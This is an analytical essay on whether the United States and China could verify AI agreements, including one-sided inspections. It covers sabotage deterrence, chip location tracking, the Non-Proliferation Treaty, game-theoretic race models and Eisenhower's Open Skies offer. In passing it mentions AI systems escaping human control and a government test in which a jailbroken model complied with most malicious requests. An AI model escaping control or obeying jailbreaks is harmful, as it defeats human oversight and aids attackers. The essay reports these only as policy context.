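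For the scheme to work, a state would have to find its rival's leading project and judge how close it was to a decisive lead, early enough to act. It would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from a company training its next commercial model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected espionage to provide much of this information, but they also suggested that the threat of sabotage could help a state demand inspections.

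Deterrence requires a state both to detect a rival's bid and to sabotage it successfully. If the state detects a bid with probability p and stops a detected bid with probability q, the rival faces a p × q chance of failure. Suppose the rival gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The chance of failure must then exceed two thirds to deter it. An 80% chance of detection and a 70% chance of successful sabotage give only 56%, so the rival still expects to gain from racing.

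The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has an observability problem, because states could miss real breakthroughs or react to imaginary ones. Sabotage may only delay a project that keeps copies of its work elsewhere. The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also imprecise, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons.

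Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues add to these doubts. Karl Mueller, writing about attacks on AI projects in general, notes that covert attacks are hard to attribute and therefore hard to deter with threats of punishment. He also argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. James Fearon, writing about nuclear deterrence, thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, a rival's AI lead is less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and a threat to risk war over it is less believable.

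### Which AI rules could do without inspectors

A rule is most likely to last without inspections when each government would want it within its own borders anyway. Keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands is the clearest case. Stopping terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons is another, since a lax country endangers itself. An agreement to warn each other about AI systems that escape human control also needs little checking, although a government may be tempted to stay silent about an embarrassing incident.

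Reciprocity could support steps that are visible and easy to undo. For example, the two governments might take turns publishing their methods for testing dangerous models, and either could stop if the other published nothing useful. Reciprocity might also support limits on very large data centres, if satellites can detect enough of them.

The case for doing without inspections is weakest for a cap on training compute or a ban on automating AI research. Under either, a government would have to give up something it badly wants. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A cap could also shift the race to whatever it did not count, as the naval treaty did with cruisers and SALT I did with warheads. Developers might put the same effort into getting more from each chip. Rivals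 would also have much less time to respond to a violation. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty had about three years' warning of an extra battleship, while a 35-day training run could end before a rival's analysts agreed on what it was.

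## The case for inspecting the rival while keeping one's own models closed

A government that leads in AI could ask to see its rival's work while showing none of its own. The best-known plans for keeping America ahead of China mostly don't ask for this, but they rest on beliefs that make equal inspections look like a bad deal for the United States.

### What the leader has to lose

Suppose American models are a year ahead of Chinese ones, and each side's inspectors have the same small chance of copying the other's weights. Chinese developers could save up to a year of work with a copied American model, while American developers would learn very little from a copied Chinese one. Equal access would therefore be far riskier for the United States.

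Many Americans also think a leak to Beijing would do more harm than a leak to Washington. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to automate repression, hack foreign infrastructure and strengthen its army. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In an American government test, when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

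These figures give Washington a reason to look closely at Chinese models, but the testers got the DeepSeek result without an inspection because the company had released the model's weights. Inspections would matter more if Chinese developers kept their best models private, as Anthropic thinks they have begun to do.

The leader may also have something to offer besides openness. Chinese developers have wanted American chips, so Washington could sell them in exchange for inspections. China could check that it was getting its side of the bargain by counting the chips as they arrived, without visiting American laboratories. The sales would also discourage cheating. In the earlier example, a breach worth 10 was worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeded two thirds. If a cheat who was caught also lost chip deliveries worth 10, on top of the original loss of 5, the threshold would fall to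 10/25, or 40%.

This is probably the best argument for one-way inspection, but China could use the same chips to break the limit. Washington could sell slower chips or rent out computing power that it could cut off, but either precaution would make the offer less attractive.

### Plans that depend on an American lead

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and in the other, Chinese developers have almost caught up. To secure the lead, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, and punish them for training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage. The paper doesn't ask for inspections. An embargo doesn't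 require China's consent, so Washington only has to verify where the chips go.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that DeepSeek would keep making near-frontier models only if it could get enough chips. In September 2026 he turned to what a lead might be used for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps for slowing AI development:

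1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

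Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, but his plan has democracies working together before any deal with China, and it depends on their being ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his reasoning: democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If American companies are six months ahead, they can delay for about six months before Chinese companies catch up. This explains why Amodei, in an essay about slowing down, also urged the US government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports.

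A government that plans to use up its lead has to know how long the lead is, so Amodei's plan implies that the United States will watch China closely. That doesn't mean only China should be inspected, and the third step as he outlines it would be compatible with checks on both sides. Bauschard worries about the lead itself, because Beijing could decide it has little time left to act and try to disrupt the lead before it becomes permanent.

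*America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that the United States could slow down without any agreement. If Chinese developers progress largely by imitating public American models, as the essay claims, slower American releases would slow China too, "no treaty required". The essay describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. It also notes that American companies could release models more slowly while continuing to advance in private. That would preserve their lead but give China good reason to doubt that they had slowed down.

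Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases the argument on computing power instead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so it could use some of that advantage for safety without falling behind. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The United States could match that half from its 9 units and have 8.5 left for running AI systems, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. Parrack also warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can steal model weights, and that American companies aren't on course to stop a determined state from doing so.

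None of this requires inspectors in China. But both arguments would need revising if American intelligence found that Chinese developers had far more chips or relied far less on American models than expected.

A lead can also help a state get to negotiations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a report by the Washington think tank IFP, recommends extending the American lead partly to gain leverage in international talks. The report also recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This could lead to inspections, though nothing in the recommendation requires them to be one-sided.

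### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay within two days. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to deny China chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

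The officials treated a company executive's essay as American policy, which it wasn't. President Trump answered the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But Xiang had identified a real difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly said that Beijing finds it ironic for Washington to ask for collaboration while restricting the computing power that collaboration would need.

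China objected to the chip controls and the pursuit of a lead, which is little evidence of how it would respond to a proposal for inspections. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that China could also reconsider its opposition to slowing down as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Checking where exported chips are

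Location checks on exported chips are the nearest thing to one-way inspection that governments could soon have. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, while the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

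distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two thirds the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further.

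Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is close, while a slow one could mean either smuggling or a congested network. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip with no internet connection can't reply, though the missing reply would give investigators a reason to visit.

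Even a perfect location check wouldn't show what a chip was computing or for whom. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Those chips would pass a location check because they are where they are supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, such as location signals or on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and argues that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice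 to stop smugglers from hiding the evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that could indicate which country a chip is in. A year later the company said foreign firms renting out its chips would have to use the software, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

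In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of the bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

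The law would give the United States a narrow kind of one-way transparency. Washington would learn where American chips were in other countries without revealing anything to foreign governments about chips in the United States. But the law would enforce export controls, not an arms control agreement, because China would not have accepted any limit. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

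### The dispute over the H20

China had already shown how it might react to tracking. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It relented in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

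Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator didn't publish evidence of any. The regulator may have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and over the following weeks officials discouraged them from buying the H20. But the worry had some basis, because a buyer who can't examine a chip's internal software has trouble confirming that it contains only a location check and not a switch that can disable the chip. If Washington asked China to accept tracking on trust, it would recreate the problem that verification is supposed to solve.

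### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best precedent for unequal inspections is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to make them. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites, but they choose which ones, and the inspections don't cover their weapons.

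In return, the countries without weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations by the nuclear powers towards disarmament. Even so, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets while American companies kept theirs. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA too. The United States accepted inspections to make the treaty seem less unfair to other countries, not to prove that it had no nuclear weapons, since everyone knew it had thousands.

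Almost every country has joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. It has lasted partly because the countries without nuclear weapons all accept equal inspections, so a country that gives up the bomb learns that its neighbours have probably given it up too. Many members also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and needed reactors or fuel that suppliers would withhold if they refused inspections. The inspectors work for an international agency rather than for a rival.

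Although the Soviet Union promised in the treaty to negotiate on disarmament, its stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, and members still complain that disarmament is too slow. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

A similar bargain over AI would be much harder to make with China. China has no stronger ally to protect it, and the inspections would mainly reassure its chief rival, because few of its neighbours are close to building frontier models. It is also one of the five countries that the nuclear treaty exempts, so it would be moving from the privileged side of an unequal system to the disadvantaged side. When the United States and the Soviet Union were near-equals in nuclear weapons, neither agreed to open its forces to the other without similar access in return.

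Unequal inspections might work better if the United States and China led them together and applied them to countries further behind. That would follow the nuclear precedent more closely, but it wouldn't help Washington and Beijing verify each other's compliance.

### Could China do without American chips?

A state that must accept foreign checks to buy chips has a reason to make its own. As it makes more of them, American location checks cover less of its computing power, and the threat to cut off supplies weakens. India took a similar path with nuclear reactors. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada cut off its help, and India spent the following decades building its own heavy-water reactors. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with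 India even though it still hadn't joined the treaty.

China may be doing the same with chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy, as the country tried to build its own, AsiaOne reports. He thought China was probably many years behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also notes that Beijing was subsidising chips well before the export controls began, so treating China more equally might not have stopped it from trying to build its own.

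If these estimates are right, American leverage could last for several important years. Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming the economy by 2028, and on that timetable a supplier's advantage wouldn't need to last for decades. But the leverage works only if Washington is willing to sell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills that Scott approved, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An embargo gives China no reason to accept inspections if accepting them can't end it.

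## How one-way transparency changes what each state does

Inspectors may learn secrets they don't need to check compliance. The formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is built around this risk, and it shows why a state that isn't cheating may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

### The transparency and security requirements

In the model, states A and B bargain over disputed issues, and B may try to arm. In each round, A either acts against B (for instance by invading, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons) or offers a settlement. B decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out immediately. If it fails, B can try again later, and A may notice the attempt, which is more likely if B has admitted monitors.

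Without a deal, B tries to arm in secret, and A may respond with a war or an arms race that is costly for both. A deal avoids those costs, and A can use the savings to reward B for not arming.

Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 100 to the two states together, while a war now would leave A with 50 and B with 40 and destroy the other 10. A can then offer B at most 50 not to arm, which is the 40 B would get from war plus the 10 that peace saves. Suppose also that trying to arm would reduce B's payoff by 1 and have a 20% chance of success, and that B could demand 85 if it succeeded.

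If B complies, it gets 50. If it cheats, it pays 1 and has a 20% chance of getting 85. Otherwise it gets 40 if A catches it and 50 if A doesn't. If A detects a failed attempt with probability d, a cheating B can expect

−1 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × [40d + 50(1 − d)] = 56 − 8d

B complies only if this is no more than 50, so d must be at least 75%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies can meet it, the deal needs no inspectors.

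Suppose they can't, and B admits inspectors. B could still expel them and try to arm openly, which would be worth −1 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. The deal must therefore give B at least 48, leaving A no more than 52. But the inspectors may learn where B's forces are vulnerable. If that raises what A could expect from a war from 50 to 55, A will want at least 55 to stay at peace. The two states now need 103 between them, and peace is worth only 100, so at least one would do better by breaking the deal. Inspectors must therefore learn little enough that A still prefers peace, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

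A deal is impossible if every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also makes war too attractive. But if inspectors learn only whether B is complying, a deal is always possible in the model, even when B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would discover any cheating by B at once and be no worse off than if there had been no deal.

That result is encouraging for AI, where breakout could be very fast. But in the main version of the model only B can arm, so A doesn't have to give up a programme of its own. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both can arm. Still, a government that had paused its own AI training to get a deal might be further behind when it started to respond.

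Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons, in the talks between the world wars and in the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. It's harder to know how many of the failed deals would have succeeded if inspections had been safe. The INF talks offer some evidence. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The two sides reached a deal after they narrowed the inspections.

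### Why AI may be hard to inspect safely

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who put AI in the arms control "dead zone", trace the difficulty to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more to catch a breach. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors come across more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

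After examining 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe concluded that states can usually cope when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart or when the technology is widely used, but rarely when both are true. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so many countries let inspectors in. Navies use ships for almost everything, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, so states could count battleships from outside. By the 1970s satellites had become both hard to tell apart and widely used, and three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

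AI seems to have both problems. An army can use the same model to plan deliveries and to choose targets, and AI developers have many secrets to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data.

States could make inspections easier by capping every training run above a certain size, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide which runs were military. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when the great powers could have avoided having to tell tanks from tractors by banning all motor vehicles. That ban would have done enormous harm to civilians, and a cap on all large training runs would also hold back useful products.

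States could also keep inspected sites away from other secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends against building AI data centres alongside sensitive military installations or computers that do other work. An inspector could then visit a data centre without entering a military base, although the data centre would still contain the model weights.

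The inspected state also needs to know what the inspectors' equipment records. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls this demonstrable control. A camera with a fixed low resolution is safer than one whose resolution the operator can secretly raise, but only if the inspected state can confirm which one it has admitted. To allow that check, the inspecting state may have to reveal how its equipment works.

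### Four dangers when only one side can see

Suppose state A can see state B's AI programme but B can't see A's. B then becomes easier to attack or outpace. A can learn where B's data centres are, how they get their power and which staff they depend on. If A can also see which experiments are working, it can copy the successes and skip the failures.

How much this matters depends on whether B could withstand an attack. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union used secrecy to protect its nuclear forces when a US first strike might have destroyed them, and needed it less once each side could destroy the other. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* suggests that China may similarly become more willing to take voluntary steps to reduce nuclear risks as it grows more confident that its arsenal would survive an attack. Storing copies of the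 weights at several sites might help an AI programme survive an attack, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

A might also press harder once it knows that B is weak. In the early 1930s Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", his phrase for Britain's shortage of war material. If American inspectors found that Chinese laboratories had half as many chips as Washington had assumed, Washington might tighten its export controls to try to end China's ability to compete. Or it might relax and give its own developers more time for safety work. A government that mainly fears losing is more likely to relax than one that wants the largest possible lead.

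B has to guess what A is doing and, if it is cautious, may assume the worst. Albert Einstein urged the United States to study atomic weapons because he feared a German bomb. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

If A refuses inspections, B may become more suspicious, but how much more depends on why states refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is secretly racing. A would certainly refuse inspectors if it were racing, and there is a 50% chance that it would refuse even if it weren't, to protect its secrets. After a refusal, B should put the chance that A is racing at

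0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

If A would refuse whether or not it was complying, B learns nothing from the refusal and should keep its estimate at 30%. Before 2003, American officials mistakenly took Saddam Hussein's obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, but he feared that inspectors would help his enemies overthrow him.

A leading state can't easily avoid suspicion by keeping its whole programme secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a rival would probably notice a superintelligence project from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. If the rival could steal the research, it would keep up. If it couldn't, and thought the project threatened its survival, it might attack.

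B may also respond to being watched by hiding its work or rushing to finish before A decides to act. It could spread training across smaller sites, or keep its best models for internal use, where *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says outsiders would find them harder to assess. A would then need even more intrusive monitoring to be sure of what B was doing.

This is a particular problem for schemes like MAIM, which depend on each state seeing its rival's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that fairly weak security might help by letting countries spy on each other. But the same weaknesses could let thieves steal the model weights, and few governments would accept weak security that helps a rival decide whether to sabotage their laboratories.

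### An illustrative calculation

Being watched can also make restraint easier, because a state has less reason to race in secret if its rival will notice. An invented example helps to compare this benefit with the dangers. A and B each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. B's payoffs are:

- 4 if both hold back
- 3 if B races while A holds back
- 2 if both race
- 0 if B holds back while A races

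Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, B would rather hold back if it were sure that A would too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, since even the winner might lose control of what it built.

Let t be the chance that A would hold back if B did. If neither can see the other, racing doesn't change A's behaviour. B gets 4t on average by holding back and 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t, by racing. It holds back if

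4t ≥ 2 + t, so t ≥ 2/3

Now suppose A can see B, learns nothing else, and races whenever B does. B can no longer get 3 by racing while A holds back, so racing is worth 2. B holds back if 4t ≥ 2, that is, if t ≥ 1/2. At t = 0.6, one-way transparency makes the rivalry safer, because B would race if neither state could see the other but hold back if A could see it.

But if A's inspectors learn B's secrets, B might lose a further 4 when it holds back and A races. Assume that B would expel the inspectors before racing, so this loss applies only if it holds back. B then needs

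4t − 4(1 − t) ≥ 2, so t ≥ 3/4

B now needs more trust in A than it did when neither could see the other.

Next, let B see A as well. If A races, B can start racing too, and it ends up with 2 minus a cost of 0.5 for starting late. With no leak, B holds back if

4t + 1.5(1 − t) ≥ 2, so t ≥ 1/5

Mutual checks have made B willing to hold back even if it thinks A will probably race. With the leak, however, the 1.5 falls to −2.5, and

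4t − 2.5(1 − t) ≥ 2, so t ≥ 4.5/6.5, or about 0.69

| What the states can see | Trust that B needs to hold back |
|---|---|
| Neither sees the other | 2/3 (0.67) |
| A sees B, no leak | 1/2 (0.50) |
| A sees B, with a leak | 3/4 (0.75) |
| Each sees the other, no leak | 1/5 (0.20) |
| Each sees the other, with a leak | about 0.69 |

The leak more than cancels the benefit of mutual checks, leaving B slightly less willing to hold back than if neither side could see anything. In this example, one-way inspection helps as long as the leak's harm to B is less than 2, and mutual inspection helps as long as it is less than 3.5.

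The results also depend on whether B can stop the leak. If A watches by satellite or has an agent inside B's laboratory, B may lose 4 whenever A races, even if B races too. B would then hold back at t ≥ 1/4, because it would do very badly in a race. It would be easier to restrain but worse off, and would have a strong incentive to hide its work from A.

The value of t can also change. If A had been racing out of fear, it might stop once it could see that B was holding back, but if A wanted to dominate, it might see that B was unprepared and speed up. If one-way inspection lowered t from 0.6 to 0.45, B would race even if nothing leaked. The case for one-way transparency is therefore strongest when B already has some reason to trust A, and rivals often have no such reason.

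### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Even shared information can be dangerous if it shows two rivals that they are close in capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

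The teams all mind losing to the same degree, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level in equilibrium is

safety = lead over the second team / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team that knows it is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. A team that leads by 1 or more can afford full safety.

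Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. The order can change when the teams are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risks in the same three cases are 50%, 78% and 67%, so shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

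In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a measure of how decisive a small lead is, which they call m. If one state's score is higher by 0.2, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2m))

This is 55% when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. In their main example, with high enmity, shared knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m rises above roughly 6. When m is lower than that, a state that knows it is far behind gives up on winning and doesn't cut corners. At higher values, two states that know they are close have so much to gain from a small advantage that they cut safety drastically.

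Cold War races show both effects. When the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, the United States thought it was behind and built missiles quickly. Honest disclosure might have prevented that. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Americans learned that the two countries were closer in capability than they had thought, and they hurried to catch up.

Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive once scientists learn which methods work, as the race for the atomic bomb did. If AI follows that pattern, telling rivals exactly where they stand could help early in the race but do harm near the end.

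Other work suggests that it matters who is behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's unsafe choices were more closely related to their position in the race than to the level of risk or their own attitude to it. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but they may feel the same pressure.

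Even an inspection that goes as planned could encourage the leading state to race, by making it confident that its rival is far behind. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty means that neither side can count on winning.

These results don't directly apply to one-way transparency, because neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which one side knows both capabilities and the other knows only its own. Both also study races in which states can't agree to slow down together. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could affect the race differently if states could make agreements and respond to what they saw. The models are more useful for deciding what inspectors should report. A government may need to know that its rival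 is below an agreed limit, but it could be safer not to know how close the rival is to overtaking it.

### Can a state reassure its rival by opening itself?

Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, argues that supporters of nuclear disarmament too often assume that more openness means more security. Disarmament will take years, and disclosures made while countries still have nuclear weapons could trigger a build-up or make nuclear use more likely. His objection applies to AI as well. A published list of data centres might reassure a rival that expected more of them, or help it plan an attack.

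Still, a state can sometimes reassure a rival by opening up without asking for anything in return. In the illustrative game, suppose that A lets B see its laboratories but can't see B's. If B holds back, it can respond to A's racing and expects 4t + 1.5(1 − t). If it races, A won't notice, so it expects 2 + t. B holds back if

1.5 + 2.5t ≥ 2 + t, so t ≥ 1/3

B needed t ≥ 1/2 when A could see B and nothing leaked. A would therefore encourage B's restraint more by opening itself than by inspecting B, which counts against the view that the stronger state should inspect while staying closed. But the advantage depends on how easily B can respond. If B lost 1 instead of 0.5 by starting late, the two arrangements would work equally well, and if it lost 2, it would gain nothing from seeing A. If A opened itself without inspecting B, it would also not know whether B was holding back.

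In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the harder problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a huge AI lead to end their independence. One option is costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would be reluctant to take. For example, a president could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

Such signals may not be enough. A large penalty today could look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful, so an aggressive government might accept it and wait. A peaceful government might also lose an election or change its mind once it had overwhelming power. Inspections showing that American laboratories are behaving well this year wouldn't solve either problem.

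Patell and Guest think restraint is more promising if rivals are unsure how much they have to fear. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI could give a country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would gain that advantage if it were possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 12.5%. If China would consider a preventive attack only when the risk was above 10%, the United States could get below that level without convincing China that it was harmless. Reducing the last probability to 35% would lower the combined risk to 8.75%.

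A state leading in AI could also reveal its intentions without revealing its model weights. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American models are meant to follow. The government could easily publish those rules, but China would still have to believe that the military's models followed them too.

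## What happened when one state could see and the other could not

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union could see much more of the United States than the Americans could see of it. Soviet diplomats in Washington could read the newspapers and the published hearings on the defence budget, and buy maps of the whole country. American visitors to the Soviet Union saw what their hosts chose to show them. Twining, the head of the US Air Force, toured Soviet bases and factories as an invited guest in June 1956. In *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, he told President Eisenhower that the visitors had met "a blank wall" on bomber production, missiles and nuclear weapons.

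In an early case of one-way transparency, the United States couldn't see Soviet forces and responded by arming. It was the stronger of the two states, but many of its officials still assumed the worst. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same new bombers past the crowd twice, and American attachés counted far more than existed. The following year Congress added nearly a billion dollars to the air force budget to close a "bomber gap" that turned out not to exist.

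### Eisenhower's offer of 1955

The Open Skies proposal came out of a meeting of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia in June 1955. The experts believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), they wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it wasn't, the United States could start a large spending programme to stay ahead.

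Eisenhower made the offer in Geneva on 21 July. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said it seemed to have real merit, but the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, contradicted him at the buffet soon afterwards. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". He said the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, that he would have paid many rubles during the war for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov agreed that this was true in wartime.

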